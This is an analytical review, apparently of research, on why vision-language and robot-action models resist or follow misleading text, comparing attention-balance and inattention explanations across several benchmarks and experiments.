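The balance explanation is easiest to test as the claim that robust models split their total attention about equally between the image and the text, while text-following models give clearly more to the text. This applies to the layers where the model's answer forms, excluding attention to the system prompt.

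This version has a gap, because a model that gave 95% of its attention to the image would presumably resist false text too, so resistance alone is not evidence of balance. A model with balanced attention also takes in the text and can use it when it is correct. An even split still cannot explain by itself how a model accepts true text and rejects false text, since the split could be the same in both cases. The outcome would also have to depend on the content the tokens carry, such as how clearly the image shows a pepper.

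According to the inattention explanation, a particular claim within a long text receives such a small share of attention, both directly and through other tokens, that it rarely changes the answer. Such a model could still attend closely to a one-line caption, because the same total attention spread over more text leaves less for each sentence.

Dos Santos and colleagues describe two models that come close to this. One version of InstructBLIP concentrated on the images in its prompt and ignored the captions. An Idefics2 model trained to follow instructions seemed to ignore the middle of its input after the first layer. The researchers wanted to know whether models learn to write captions from examples, so they did not test either model with false text. They conclude that models need "balanced attention across modalities" to make better use of examples.

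Since both explanations predict that a model will resist long false text, telling them apart takes other tests:

| Test | If the model is balanced | If the model is inattentive to long text |
|---|---|---|
| Add correct text to questions it gets wrong from the image alone | Accuracy rises, whether the text is short or long | Accuracy rises little when the text is long |
| Ask it to repeat a detail from a long text | It usually can | It often can't |
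| Add a short false text | It keeps most of its correct answers | It loses more of them |
| Add a long false text | It keeps about as many as with a short one | It keeps more than with a short one |
| Measure attention to the relevant sentence as the text grows | The share stays substantial | The share falls towards zero |

The recall test is informative mainly when a model fails it. Asking a model to repeat a detail can draw its attention to the text, so it could pass even if it had ignored the detail while answering the question about the picture. The test with correct text avoids this problem because the question stays the same. But it requires questions that the model gets wrong from the image alone, since correct text can't improve an answer that is already right.

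Two hypothetical models show why one test is not enough. Each answers 70 of 100 questions correctly from the image alone, and each image takes up 1,000 tokens. A researcher then adds a 20-token statement, either alone or inside an otherwise irrelevant document of 2,000 tokens. Model A always gives half its attention to the image and half to the text. In the long document, it gives the statement 40% of its total attention. Model B gives 30% to the image and spreads the other 70% evenly over all the text tokens. The statement therefore gets the whole 70% when it stands alone but only 0.7% in the long document.

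| Correct answers out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 70 | 70 |
| Short false text | 64 | 35 |
| Long false text | 63 | 67 |
| Short true text | 88 | 90 |
| Long true text | 87 | 72 |

A benchmark that used only long false text would rank model B as slightly more robust than model A. The other rows show that model B resists long false text because it misses the false statement in it. Model B loses half of its correct answers when the false statement appears alone, and it gains only two when a true statement appears in a long document, compared with 17 for model A.

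The usual attention measures would not show this. Model B gives more total attention to text, which should make it easy to mislead if the balance explanation is right, yet it resists long false text well. The dominance index is even less helpful. With the long document, it is 0.5 for model A and about 1.2 for model B, so model B looks closer to balanced even though it pays little attention to the statement itself. The share of attention that goes to the statement does distinguish the models, at 40% for model A and 0.7% for model B.

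Published experiments often change several of these conditions at once. Chen, Chakka and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B what was visible in short videos, and it answered 76.68% of the questions correctly. A short false caption before the question lowered its accuracy to 37.81%, while 10,000 random tokens after the question lowered it only to 63.65%. The long text did less harm than the short text, as inattention predicts, but it also made no false claim about the video and came after the question instead of before it. A cleaner comparison would put the same caption in the same place, once alone and once inside a long document, and repeat both versions with a true caption.

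## Does more attention to the image go with keeping the answer?

Within a single model, attention to the image might be higher when the model keeps its answer despite false text than when it changes it. Across models, those that attend more to the image might keep more of their answers. Neither link implies the other. Suppose model A gives the image 60% of its attention when it keeps an answer and 50% when it changes one, while model B gives it 40% and 30%. Both models attend more to the image when they keep an answer, but model B could still keep more of its answers overall. The balance explanation is about differences between models, whereas most published measurements compare answers from the same model.

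### Early results disagreed

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs*, wrote 893 pairs of multiple-choice questions about images. One question in each pair asks directly about something in the picture, and the other is a leading question that adds a false assumption, a hypothetical change or an irrelevant detail. When a model answered the direct question correctly, it still got the leading question wrong between 18% (Llama 3.2-90B) and 62% (VILA1.5-13B) of the time.

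To find out why, the researchers examined the final layer of two versions of LLaVA-1.6. The answer tokens attended most to the system prompt, then to the question, and least to the image. The question tokens also attended less to the image when the question was leading. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models neglect the image, but they used an unusual statistic. They found the largest weight each question token gave to any single image token, then kept only the smallest of these values. A longer question gives more chances for a low value, so extra words alone could produce part of the drop.

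Amara, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Why Context Matters in VQA & Reasoning*, found that the image received more attention than any other part of the input. (VQA stands for visual question answering.) One of their four models was LLaVA-NeXT, also called LLaVA-1.6, so the disagreement with Liu and colleagues probably comes from how the two papers measured attention. Amara and colleagues added up the weights on all the image tokens, while Liu and colleagues looked for the single token with the highest weight. An image with thousands of tokens can easily have the largest total even if none of them has the highest weight.

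Amara and colleagues used 100 images, each with a yes/no question that can be answered only from the image, and added a short passage that either supported or contradicted the image. In one example, the image is a traditional Chinese painting, the question is whether it is European, and the misleading passage describes pupils in an old German schoolhouse. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT both answered correctly from the picture alone and wrongly with the passage. Across the 100 images, misleading passages lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy to about what it scored when a black square replaced the picture. A model can therefore give most of its attention to the image and still switch to a wrong answer when the text is misleading.

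Image attention also did not predict which answers were right. Within each of the four models, its correlation with accuracy was between −0.014 and 0.087, and even the highest value accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The published figures combine supporting and misleading passages, so opposite effects may have cancelled out. A change of prompt provides stronger evidence. When Amara and colleagues prompted LLaVA to answer from the passage, its accuracy rose with supporting passages and fell with misleading ones, but its division of attention hardly changed.

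Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Verb Mirage*, found a case in which wrong answers came with more attention to the image. They asked LLaVA-1.5 about actions, such as whether someone is washing a cup when the person in the picture is only holding it. When the correct answer was "no", the model put a larger share of its final-layer attention on the image if it wrongly said "yes". There was no clear difference on multiple-choice questions. The wrong answers did come with less attention to the important part of the picture, so where the model attended may have mattered more than how much it attended to the image as a whole. The questions came without any separate misleading text, so they are limited evidence about robustness to it.

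### A closer comparison of true and false text

GIB-200K, the benchmark in *The Illusion of Grounding*, contains 200,000 items based on everyday photographs, with questions about objects, colours and positions, such as "What color is the bus?" Each item comes with a short document, usually a caption, that contains the right answer. The false version of the document replaces only that answer with a similar one, such as a neighbouring colour, so the two versions have nearly the same length and wording.

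The researchers tested four open models on 2,000 of the items. With the true document, each model's accuracy was between 92.5% and 94.2%. With the false document, accuracy fell to about 54% for InternVL3-8B, 44% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 32% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 24% for a small LLaVA model with 0.5 billion parameters. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model tested on 500 items, fell from 96.8% to 60.2%.

These drops overstate the loss of robustness, because some of the answers in the first condition came from the true document. Another test, in which the researchers replaced each answer with the one the model gave without any document, implies that the picture alone was enough for about 73% of the questions for InternVL3, 75% for Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6, and 68% for the small LLaVA. Relative to those figures, InternVL3 kept roughly 74% of its accuracy under false text, Qwen2-VL 59%, LLaVA-1.6 43% and the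 small LLaVA 35%, so the ranking stays the same. The three larger models were almost equally good at answering from the picture, so that ability can't explain why their robustness differed so much.

InternVL3's robustness did not come from ignoring text. Given a heavily blurred picture and a true document, it answered 97% of the questions correctly, compared with about 44% from the blurred picture alone. The other models did about as well with the true document. Adding more text also did more harm. With one true document and 20 false ones, InternVL3's accuracy fell to 49% and the small LLaVA's to 20%. We would expect the opposite if the models stopped attending to text as it got longer, although here the number of false claims grew along with the length.

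### How much weight each source deserves

To judge each model against the strength of its own evidence, the researchers compared it with an "ideal observer", a standard from research on human perception that combines independent pieces of evidence by Bayes' rule. They measured evidence in log-odds, written LO, which is the logarithm of the probability of the document's claim divided by the probability of the image's answer. For an ideal observer,

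LO(image, text) − LO(neither) = [LO(image) − LO(neither)] + [LO(text) − LO(neither)]

LO(image) comes from a run with the picture and no document, LO(text) from a run with a blank picture and the false document, and LO(neither) from a run with a blank picture and no document. Subtracting LO(neither) removes any preference the model has without evidence. If the equation holds, the combined effect of both sources equals the sum of their separate effects.

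Real models depart from this, so the researchers fitted a weight to each source:

y = w_I · x_I + w_T · x_T

y is the left-hand side of the equation above, and x_I and x_T are the two bracketed terms for the image and the text. For an ideal observer, both weights equal 1. The fit covers sharp, moderately blurred and heavily blurred images.

In the pizza example, suppose a model has no initial preference, the picture makes pepper 10 times as likely as broccoli, and the false sentence makes broccoli 8 times as likely as pepper. An ideal observer would favour pepper by 10 to 8, or 1.25 to 1. With the weights fitted to LLaVA-1.6, the same evidence favours broccoli by about 1.2 to 1, while with InternVL3's weights it favours pepper by about 2.2 to 1.

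| Model | Weight on image evidence | Weight on text evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight | Correct answers given up for the false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 47.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 62.3 |
| LLaVA 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 71.4 |

(The last column starts from the answers that were correct with the true document.)

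Across the four models, robustness rises steadily as the weight on text falls relative to the weight on the image, with no sign of a peak at an even split. Qwen2-VL's two weights are nearly equal, and it gave up almost half of its correct answers. InternVL3 clearly favours the image and gave up fewer. We should expect this pattern from a test in which the image is always right and the text always wrong.

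These weights come from the models' answers, not from their attention. The ratios and the last column both describe how the models answered when the sources disagreed, so they were likely to match, and the match explains less than it seems to. The weights are also averages over varied behaviour. The ideal observer's simple sum accounted for only 35% to 56% of the variation in the models' combined responses.

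### Following the text or preferring a word

A model that gives the document's answer may be following the text, or it may simply prefer that answer. To separate the two possibilities, the researchers matched items into 816 "flip pairs". For example, one item might show a cat while the document claims a dog, and the other might show a dog while the document claims a cat. A model that follows the text answers "dog" and then "cat", while one that follows the image answers "cat" and then "dog". A model that answers "dog" both times matches the text once and the image once, which the researchers attribute to a preference for that concept.

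| Model | Followed the text in both (%) | Followed the image in both (%) | Gave the same answer in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 15 | 52 | 33 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18 | 47 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 41 | 19 | 41 |
| LLaVA 0.5B | 56 | 16 | 28 |

Each pair in the last column contributes one answer that agrees with the text. These pairs account for about half of the text-following answers from InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL, a third of those from LLaVA-1.6 and a fifth of those from the small LLaVA. So in the two more robust models, much of the remaining text-following may have little to do with a general bias towards text.

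A model could give the same answer twice without preferring a concept. The two items use different photographs, so if the dog is easy to see in one and the cat is half hidden in the other, a model that sensibly relies less on unclear images could answer "dog" both times. Random guessing would also produce the same answer twice in half of the pairs. A theory about the overall division of attention between image and text would not explain the answers well in any of these cases.

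### Image attention and the answer within one model

*The Illusion of Grounding* also measures attention at the last token of the prompt in every layer. It divides the attention on the image by the sum of the attention on the image and on the text after it. This leaves out the tokens before the image, which often include attention sinks.

They then tested whether a low image share, averaged over layers, predicts that the model will follow a false document. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random item on which the model followed the text has a lower image share than a random item on which it followed the image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

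The AUROC was 0.69 for InternVL3, 0.71 for LLaVA-1.6, and 0.77 for both Qwen2-VL and the small LLaVA. Within every model, answers that followed the image tended to come with more attention to it, but the link is moderate. Even at 0.77, when an answer that followed the image is paired with one that didn't, the one that didn't has the higher image share almost a quarter of the time. The image share is therefore an unreliable guide to any single answer.

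Differences between the items could also explain some of the link between attention to the image and keeping the answer. A longer document has more tokens to receive attention, and questions about position may be harder to answer from the picture than questions about objects. If the harder questions also had longer documents, a low share of attention on the image would predict following the text even if attention had no influence on the answer.

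A second comparison avoids this problem by testing each item with both the true and the false document. In the last third of the layers, the false document raised the image's share of attention by 3.9 percentage points in Qwen2-VL, 3.8 in InternVL3 and 1.1 in LLaVA-1.6, but lowered it by 1.0 point in the small LLaVA. Averaged over all layers, no model's share changed by more than 1.3 points.

This fits poorly with the idea that a model is robust because it always divides its attention evenly. The two documents differ only in the answer they claim, so the model must have processed the conflict to some extent before its late layers attended more to the image. The extra attention could be a response to the conflict rather than the reason the model keeps its answer. The researchers treat attention as a correlational signal and draw no causal conclusion from it.

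The direction of the link also depends on which answers we compare. Among answers given with false documents, a higher image share goes with fewer errors. But three of the models have both a higher image share and far more errors with false documents than with true ones. An analysis that mixed the two conditions could therefore find a weaker or even reversed link within the same model. Such mixing may partly explain why Amara and colleagues found correlations near zero.

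### When the false claim is in the model's own reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted a false statement at the start of that reasoning and let the model continue. In one example, the picture shows a boy with short hair, the question is how long his hair is, and the inserted statement is "The boy's hair is long." The researchers tested ten open models on 3,000 items, divided equally between photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. For each model, they counted only the items it had answered correctly both without an inserted statement and with a true one.

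With photographs, the models kept the right answer after the false statement only 50% of the time on average. A neutral sentence in the same place left 94% of the answers correct, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop. Uncertainty about the picture doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because the average was 47.5% even on items where a model had originally given its answer a probability above 0.99. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description containing the same fact, the average rose to 86%, so the models were much better at overruling the false statement when the evidence was written.

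For four of the models, the researchers measured how much attention went to the image over roughly the first 100 tokens after the false statement. They compared answers that recovered with answers that adopted the false claim, separately for photographs, charts and mathematics, giving 12 comparisons. In nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. In the other three, recovered answers had 30% to 36% more image attention.

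An interval that includes zero can mean that there is no difference or that there are too few errors to detect one. Qwen3-VL-30B adopted the false claim on only about 5% of the mathematics items, and its interval runs from about 16% less image attention in recovered answers to 24% more. Photographs produced more errors, so they are a better test. On photographs, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-30B had clearly more image attention when they recovered, while GLM-4.1V-9B and MiMo-VL-7B had slightly less. The interval for MiMo-VL-7B is narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny increase in image attention in recovered answers.

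The results for attention to the relevant object were also mixed. When InternVL3.5-8B recovered, it attended to the object about three times as densely as to the rest of the photograph, compared with 1.5 times when it adopted the false claim. For MiMo-VL-7B, the figure was nearly four times in both cases, so it was attending to the right place even when it repeated the error.

Lyu and colleagues also tried adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false statement. On photographs, the change in image attention matched the change in recovery fairly well. InternVL3.5-8B gained 15.1 points in recovery and 1.8 points in image attention, while GLM-4.1V-9B and MiMo-VL-7B gained less than 3 points in recovery and their image attention fell slightly. On charts, the two changes did not match. GLM-4.1V-9B had the largest increase in image attention of the four models, but its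 recovery fell by 3.6 points.

These results may not carry over to false captions and documents, because a model may treat a sentence in its own reasoning as already established. When the researchers moved the same sentence into the user's prompt, recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B and fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. They measured attention with the claim in the reasoning, whereas *The Illusion of Grounding* measured it at the end of a prompt that contained the false document. Both sets of results can be right, since image attention may help to predict whether a model accepts a false document but be a poor guide to whether it later checks its own reasoning.

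### Comparing one model with another

None of this shows that models with more image attention are more robust than others, but the photograph results from Lyu and colleagues allow a rough check. The table shows how often each model recovered and the percentage of its attention that went to the image, measured in four of its middle layers.

| Model | Recovered (%) | Image attention when it recovered (%) | Image attention when it adopted the claim (%) |
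|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.6 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 58.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.2 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 47.5 | 8.1 | 8.6 |

Of the four models, Qwen3-VL-30B recovered most often but attended to the image least, while MiMo-VL-7B recovered least often and attended to it most. Within Qwen3-VL-30B, however, more image attention went with recovery, the opposite of the pattern across the four models. That pattern is weak evidence because there are only four models and they differ in size and design. The percentages also depend on how much attention each model gives to sinks. Still, they don't support the idea that a larger image share makes a model more robust.

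The older results of Amara and colleagues don't support a link either. LLaVA-NeXT gave the image the most attention of their four models, but PaliGemma, a smaller model from Google, lost the least accuracy when the passage was misleading.

*SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does report a correlation across models. The researchers tested models that search for matching items instead of answering in words. A user photographs something and asks a short question, such as "What flower is this?" The model converts the photograph and question into a vector, then ranks a gallery of captioned images by how well they match. The benchmark has 1,145 queries. The researchers damaged the photographs, for example by blurring or cropping them, and damaged the questions with typing errors, repeated or swapped words and changes to the whole sentence. The damaged questions don't make false claims about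 the picture, so the benchmark doesn't test resistance to misleading text.

Chen, Ye and colleagues measured the fraction of attention on image tokens in eight models. The two GME models gave about 98% of their attention to the image whether or not there was a question. The two Qwen3-VL embedding models gave it 5% to 11% without a question and about 3% with one. In the other four, adding a question lowered the image's share by 15 to 20 percentage points. Within each model, damaging the question made little further difference. The researchers conclude that the division of attention depends mainly on whether text is present, not on its quality.

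This may be consistent with *The Illusion of Grounding*, even though changing one claim shifted attention there. A typing error usually leaves the meaning of a question intact, while a false caption contradicts the picture. The shift caused by false captions was also small and concentrated in the late layers, so a single number for the whole model could easily miss it.

Models whose image attention fell more when a question was added also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.63. The p-value is 0.26, so a correlation at least this strong would appear about a quarter of the time if there were no relationship. Attention was measured in eight models, but a correlation of 0.63 across eight models would give a p-value of about 0.10. A p-value of 0.26 is consistent with five models, so the correlation may leave out three. Either way, the result is too uncertain to establish that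 the drops in attention and accuracy are related across models.

The benchmark's main results also fit poorly with this explanation. Image attention in the two Qwen3-VL embedding models fell to almost nothing when a question was present, yet both models did slightly better when the question was damaged. Under this explanation, they should have done much worse. The smaller model ranked a correct item first for 64.6% of the original queries and for 66.1% to 71.0% of those with damaged questions, depending on the type of damage.

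Text can matter even when it receives very little attention. GME-7B gives only about 2% of its attention to text, but its results improved when the researchers replaced its general questions with labels that name the object, such as "A tulip" instead of "What flower is this?" The proportion of queries for which it ranked a correct item first rose by about 7.5 percentage points.

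## Do some models resist wrong text only because they pay little attention to long instructions?

The inattention explanation depends on long text diluting the attention each token gets. Attention weights add up to 1, so each extra token takes some weight from the others, and a single false sentence in a long enough document might get too little to change the answer.

### How longer text dilutes attention

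Suppose an attention head attends to 576 image tokens and a text in which 10 tokens make a false claim. Before softmax divides by the total, each image token has a weight of 1 and each text token a weight of 10. If the text has 50 tokens, the weights add up to 576 + 500 = 1,076, so the text gets 46% of the attention and the claim gets 9.3%. If the text has 500 tokens, the total is 5,576, so the text gets 90% but the claim gets only 1.8%.

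| Text tokens | Image (%) | False claim (%) | Rest of the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.5 | 9.3 | 37.2 |
| 500 | 10.3 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 98.7 |

The balance between image and text therefore depends on the length of the text as well as on the model. This head splits its attention almost evenly between the two when the text has 50 tokens, but gives the text almost nine times as much attention as the image when the text has 500, even though the scores of individual tokens haven't changed.

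Lengthening the text reduces attention to the image and the false claim by the same proportion, so the image gets 5.76 times as much attention as the claim in every row. The extra text may weaken the influence of both, but it gives the image no advantage over the claim. Dilution within one head therefore doesn't explain why a model would follow the image.

Inattention to long instructions could explain why some models resist wrong text if separate attention heads handled the image and the text. Suppose one head attends only to the image and another only to the text. When the text grows from 50 to 500 tokens, the wrong claim's share of the text head's attention falls from 20% to 2%, while the image still gets all of the image head's attention. When the layer merges the two outputs, the claim contributes a tenth of what it did before and the image contributes the same amount. Inattention can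 explain the resistance only if the model has heads like these or gives text lower attention scores as the text gets longer.

The example also gives every text token the same score, but a sentence that directly answers the question may well score higher than the text around it. If each token of the claim had a weight of 100 instead of 10, which requires a score only 2.3 points higher, the claim would get 15% of the attention in the 500-token text, more than the original claim got in the 50-token text. A relevant false sentence therefore might not be diluted, which would fit Deng and colleagues' finding that models follow irrelevant passages more often when those passages resemble the question.

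### Less attention to the prompt, more use of what it contains

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, measured something close to dilution in a real model. They took mathematics problems with diagrams and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 insert one to four sentences that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. They gave these problems to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the tokens it wrote, they measured how much attention went to the image, the prompt and its earlier reasoning.

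Without extra sentences, the prompt made up 4.25% of the tokens on average and received 8.79% of the attention, 2.07 times what it would have received if every token got the same amount. With four extra sentences, it made up 6.12% of the tokens but received only 7.45% of the attention, or 1.22 times its equal share. So the prompt lost attention even as it grew longer. That attention went to the model's own reasoning, which received more than 90% of the total throughout. The image gained none, and its share stayed below 1%.

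Accuracy fell as the researchers added more sentences, whereas the sentences should have had little effect if low attention led to neglect. The model also wrote about them at length. About 95% of its reasoning traces mentioned the extra sentence when there was one, and 97% mentioned at least one when there were four. Mentions per trace rose from about 49 to 106, and the average trace grew from 2,558 to 3,181 words. Between 41% and 89% of the added words concerned the inserted sentences, depending on how the researchers counted. When the researchers instead added irrelevant figures to the image, only about a quarter of the traces mentioned the figures.

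Bae and colleagues suggest that the model restates a sentence from the prompt in its reasoning, and later steps attend to the restatement. Attention to the original sentence can fall while its content spreads through the reasoning. The inserted sentences were irrelevant, not false, so this experiment doesn't show how the model would treat a claim that contradicts the diagram. Still, at least in models that reason before they answer, low attention to the prompt is weak evidence that they have missed something in it.

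Accurate text can also draw attention away from pictures. In *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) tested whether models can match a video of someone assembling furniture to the right diagram in a wordless IKEA manual. In one version of the test, a description written by Claude Opus 4.6 followed each diagram, and 96% of these descriptions fully agreed with the known parts and connections.

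In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the descriptions cut the last prompt token's attention to the diagrams from 8.1% to 3.9% and its attention to the video from 5.0% to 3.3%. Dilution within a single head would reduce both by the same proportion, but attention to the diagrams fell by 52% and attention to the video by 34%. The model may have been partly substituting the descriptions for the diagrams, although averages over many heads don't show what each head does.

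Across 17 open models, the descriptions lowered accuracy on the matching task by 3.1 points on average, and 12 of the models did worse. On a second task, putting three diagrams in order, the same kind of description raised average accuracy by 19.5 points. The models were clearly using the text, and whether it helped depended on the task. The attention figures come from one model and 100 questions, so they are only a possible explanation for the drop across all 17.

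Neither study found that models miss added text, and on GIB-200K accuracy also fell further as the researchers added false documents.

### Robot models that ignore their instructions

The clearest cases of models resisting wrong text because they neglect it come from robotics. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and produces movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. When they reworded the instructions, success rates fell by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. Moving the camera lowered the success rate of three models from about 95% to below 17%.

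The researchers then removed the instruction. On tasks that involve picking up a particular object, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, succeeded about as often as before. When they replaced all its camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero. They also changed instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items in the scene. The robot almost never completed the new task, because it tended to carry out the original one. A wrong instruction would therefore rarely mislead OpenVLA-OFT on these tasks, because it mostly ignores instructions, including correct ones.

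Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the models "tend to ignore language instructions completely" is too strong for some of the models they tested. The rewordings kept the meaning of each task, so they would not have affected a model that ignored text entirely. But OpenVLA, an earlier model, fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, and even OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points. Removing the instruction also clearly hurt OpenVLA-OFT on longer tasks with several stages.

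Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found that neglect of the instruction depends on the scene. In LIBERO-Object, each arrangement of objects goes with one task, so a model can learn to recognise the task from the picture. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction identifies the right one. The researchers kept the scene the same but replaced the instruction with one for another task possible there. They also tested gibberish and empty instructions.

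| Model | Followed the swapped instruction, LIBERO-Goal (%) | Followed the swapped instruction, LIBERO-Object (%) | Did the scene's usual task with gibberish or no instruction, LIBERO-Object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 0–1 | 97–100 |
| π0.5 | 97 | 28 | 62–72 |

These OpenVLA-OFT results come from separate versions of the model, each trained on one set of tasks. But a single version trained on several sets behaved the same way. It followed the swapped instruction 98% of the time in one kind of scene and never in the other, so neglecting instructions is not a fixed trait of the model.

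Length can't explain the difference, because the instructions in both sets are short sentences. A better explanation is that when the picture already identified the task in training, learning to use the instruction brought no benefit.

Redundancy isn't the whole explanation. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, followed the swapped instruction in 28% of the episodes, did the scene's usual task in 30% and completed neither in 42%. So the wrong instruction often disrupted the robot without redirecting it. Xie and Alanwar also trained a version of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal with a coloured square in every image that identified the task. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the model still followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained without the square. They argue that the model could already use instructions to choose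 its actions, so it had no need to learn what the square meant.

A model that succeeds without an instruction can infer the task from the scene, but it might still follow an instruction if it received one. Such success is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than failure to follow a new instruction. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, replaced the LIBERO instructions with either an empty string or "Do something". The success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94% to 25% with the empty string and 26% with "Do something". For π0.5, it fell from 95% to 50% and 47%, respectively. Both models therefore often needed the instruction, although π0.5 succeeded about half the time without it.

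Shuffling the words of the instruction lowered π0's score by about five points and did not lower π0.5's, so both models may depend more on key words than on sentence structure. At the highest masking rate Zhan and colleagues tested, which hid most of the words, π0 succeeded only 7.8% of the time, compared with 25.2% when it had no instruction. If π0 ignored its instructions, the two scores would be about the same.

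These results show that a model can resist wrong text because it doesn't use text. The researchers inferred from the robot's behaviour that the model wasn't using text, so the results don't establish that low attention weights are the reason.

### Short insistence and longer arguments

If models pay too little attention to long text, a long persuasive message should mislead them less than a short one. ConText-VQA allows a rough check because one of its four kinds of message, which simply insists on the wrong answer, is shorter than the others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that six of the eleven models kept after one message.

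| Model | Insistence | Supposed visual details | Claimed expertise | Appeal to emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8 | 42.6 | 59.1 | 73.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.0 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 10.5 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 31.6 | 49.6 | 52.5 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.4 | 79.6 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 91.6 |

GPT-4o fits the prediction, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B does the opposite. Of the eleven models, four resisted every kind of longer message better than insistence, three resisted every kind worse, and four had mixed results. On average, the models kept 50.9% of their answers after insistence and 52.1% after the longer messages, so longer messages were not generally easier to resist.

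The message lengths also make this a weak test. In Zhang and colleagues' example about a bird, the insistent text has 19 words, and the argument from visual details has at least 37, though the paper prints only part of it. Each message also includes a standard sentence that states the false answer. Even the longer messages are only about a paragraph, while Deng and colleagues' web-page task includes thousands of characters of HTML. In the invented attention head above, doubling the text from 40 to 80 tokens would lower a 10-token claim's share of attention only from 10.2% to 7.3%.

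Nearly every sentence in the longer messages argues for the wrong answer, so the extra length adds misleading material rather than harmless text around a false claim. The style also changes with length. GPT-4o may follow the text more when a user insists, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B may follow it more when the argument is detailed. If so, length would explain little of either result. To separate style from length, researchers would need to test a one-line argument and a full paragraph of insistence.

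The larger LLaVA-OneVision model resisted insistence far better than the smaller one, but the smaller one did slightly better against the argument from visual details. A weak model may be harder to persuade with an argument because it understands less of it, which on a benchmark would look much like inattention to long text.

Zhang and colleagues tested length by itself with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. They replaced each persuasive message with neutral text of the same length, and accuracy stayed close to 100% over four rounds. Longer prompts alone therefore did little harm, and the large drops in accuracy came from the content of the messages. This control does not show whether the neutral text would protect the models from a false claim placed inside it.

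### Remembering an instruction without using it

A model can also retain a text but fail to act on it. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) tested text-only language models on about 1,100 conversations in which later requests depend on earlier instructions. For example, a user asks the model to keep a piece of information private, then asks for help with an email that would naturally mention it. GPT-4o's scores fell on five of the nine tasks as the number of earlier turns grew.

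GPT-4o had not simply forgotten the instructions. When a task asked it to repeat an earlier instruction, it got a perfect score for overlap with the original wording in 61% of cases and averaged 0.82 out of 1.

Han also presents attention maps for conversations in which Llama-3.2, an open model from Meta, gave wrong answers. In one, the model gave little attention to the instruction to keep information secret. In another, it had to track changes over several turns but attended mainly to the latest one. The evidence for memory comes from GPT-4o and the attention maps come from Llama-3.2, so together they don't show that a model can remember instructions it barely attends to.

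The results show that models don't always use text they can recall well, so a model that can quote a false sentence from a long document may still have answered without using it.

The paper also shows how a test can fail to reveal that a model ignores text. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 7.94 whether it saw the whole conversation or only the latest request. As with OpenVLA-OFT and the missing instruction, the score could stay the same because the task didn't require the missing text.

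### Ignoring all text or only the false part

Testing a model with correct text shows whether it neglects all text or rejects only false text. In the LIBERO-Object scenes, a valid new instruction affected OpenVLA-OFT no more than gibberish did, so the model was neglecting all text. Claude Sonnet was more selective in Deng and colleagues' photograph task, as was InternVL3-8B on GIB-200K, since both made good use of correct text.

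Inattention can't fully explain why a model treats true and false versions of a sentence differently, because the model has to process what the sentence claims before it can distinguish them. Its attention to the false version might then fall, but that would be a result of rejecting the claim.

Models can also neglect parts of a text that are irrelevant to their current step. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that navigate through buildings by following multi-step written directions. The researchers deleted one, three or five words at a time and checked whether the model's next movements changed. No deletion had any effect in about 3% of the samples for NaVILA and 48% for AwareVLN. This doesn't prove neglect because, as the researchers point out, a model can often infer a missing word from the words around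 it.

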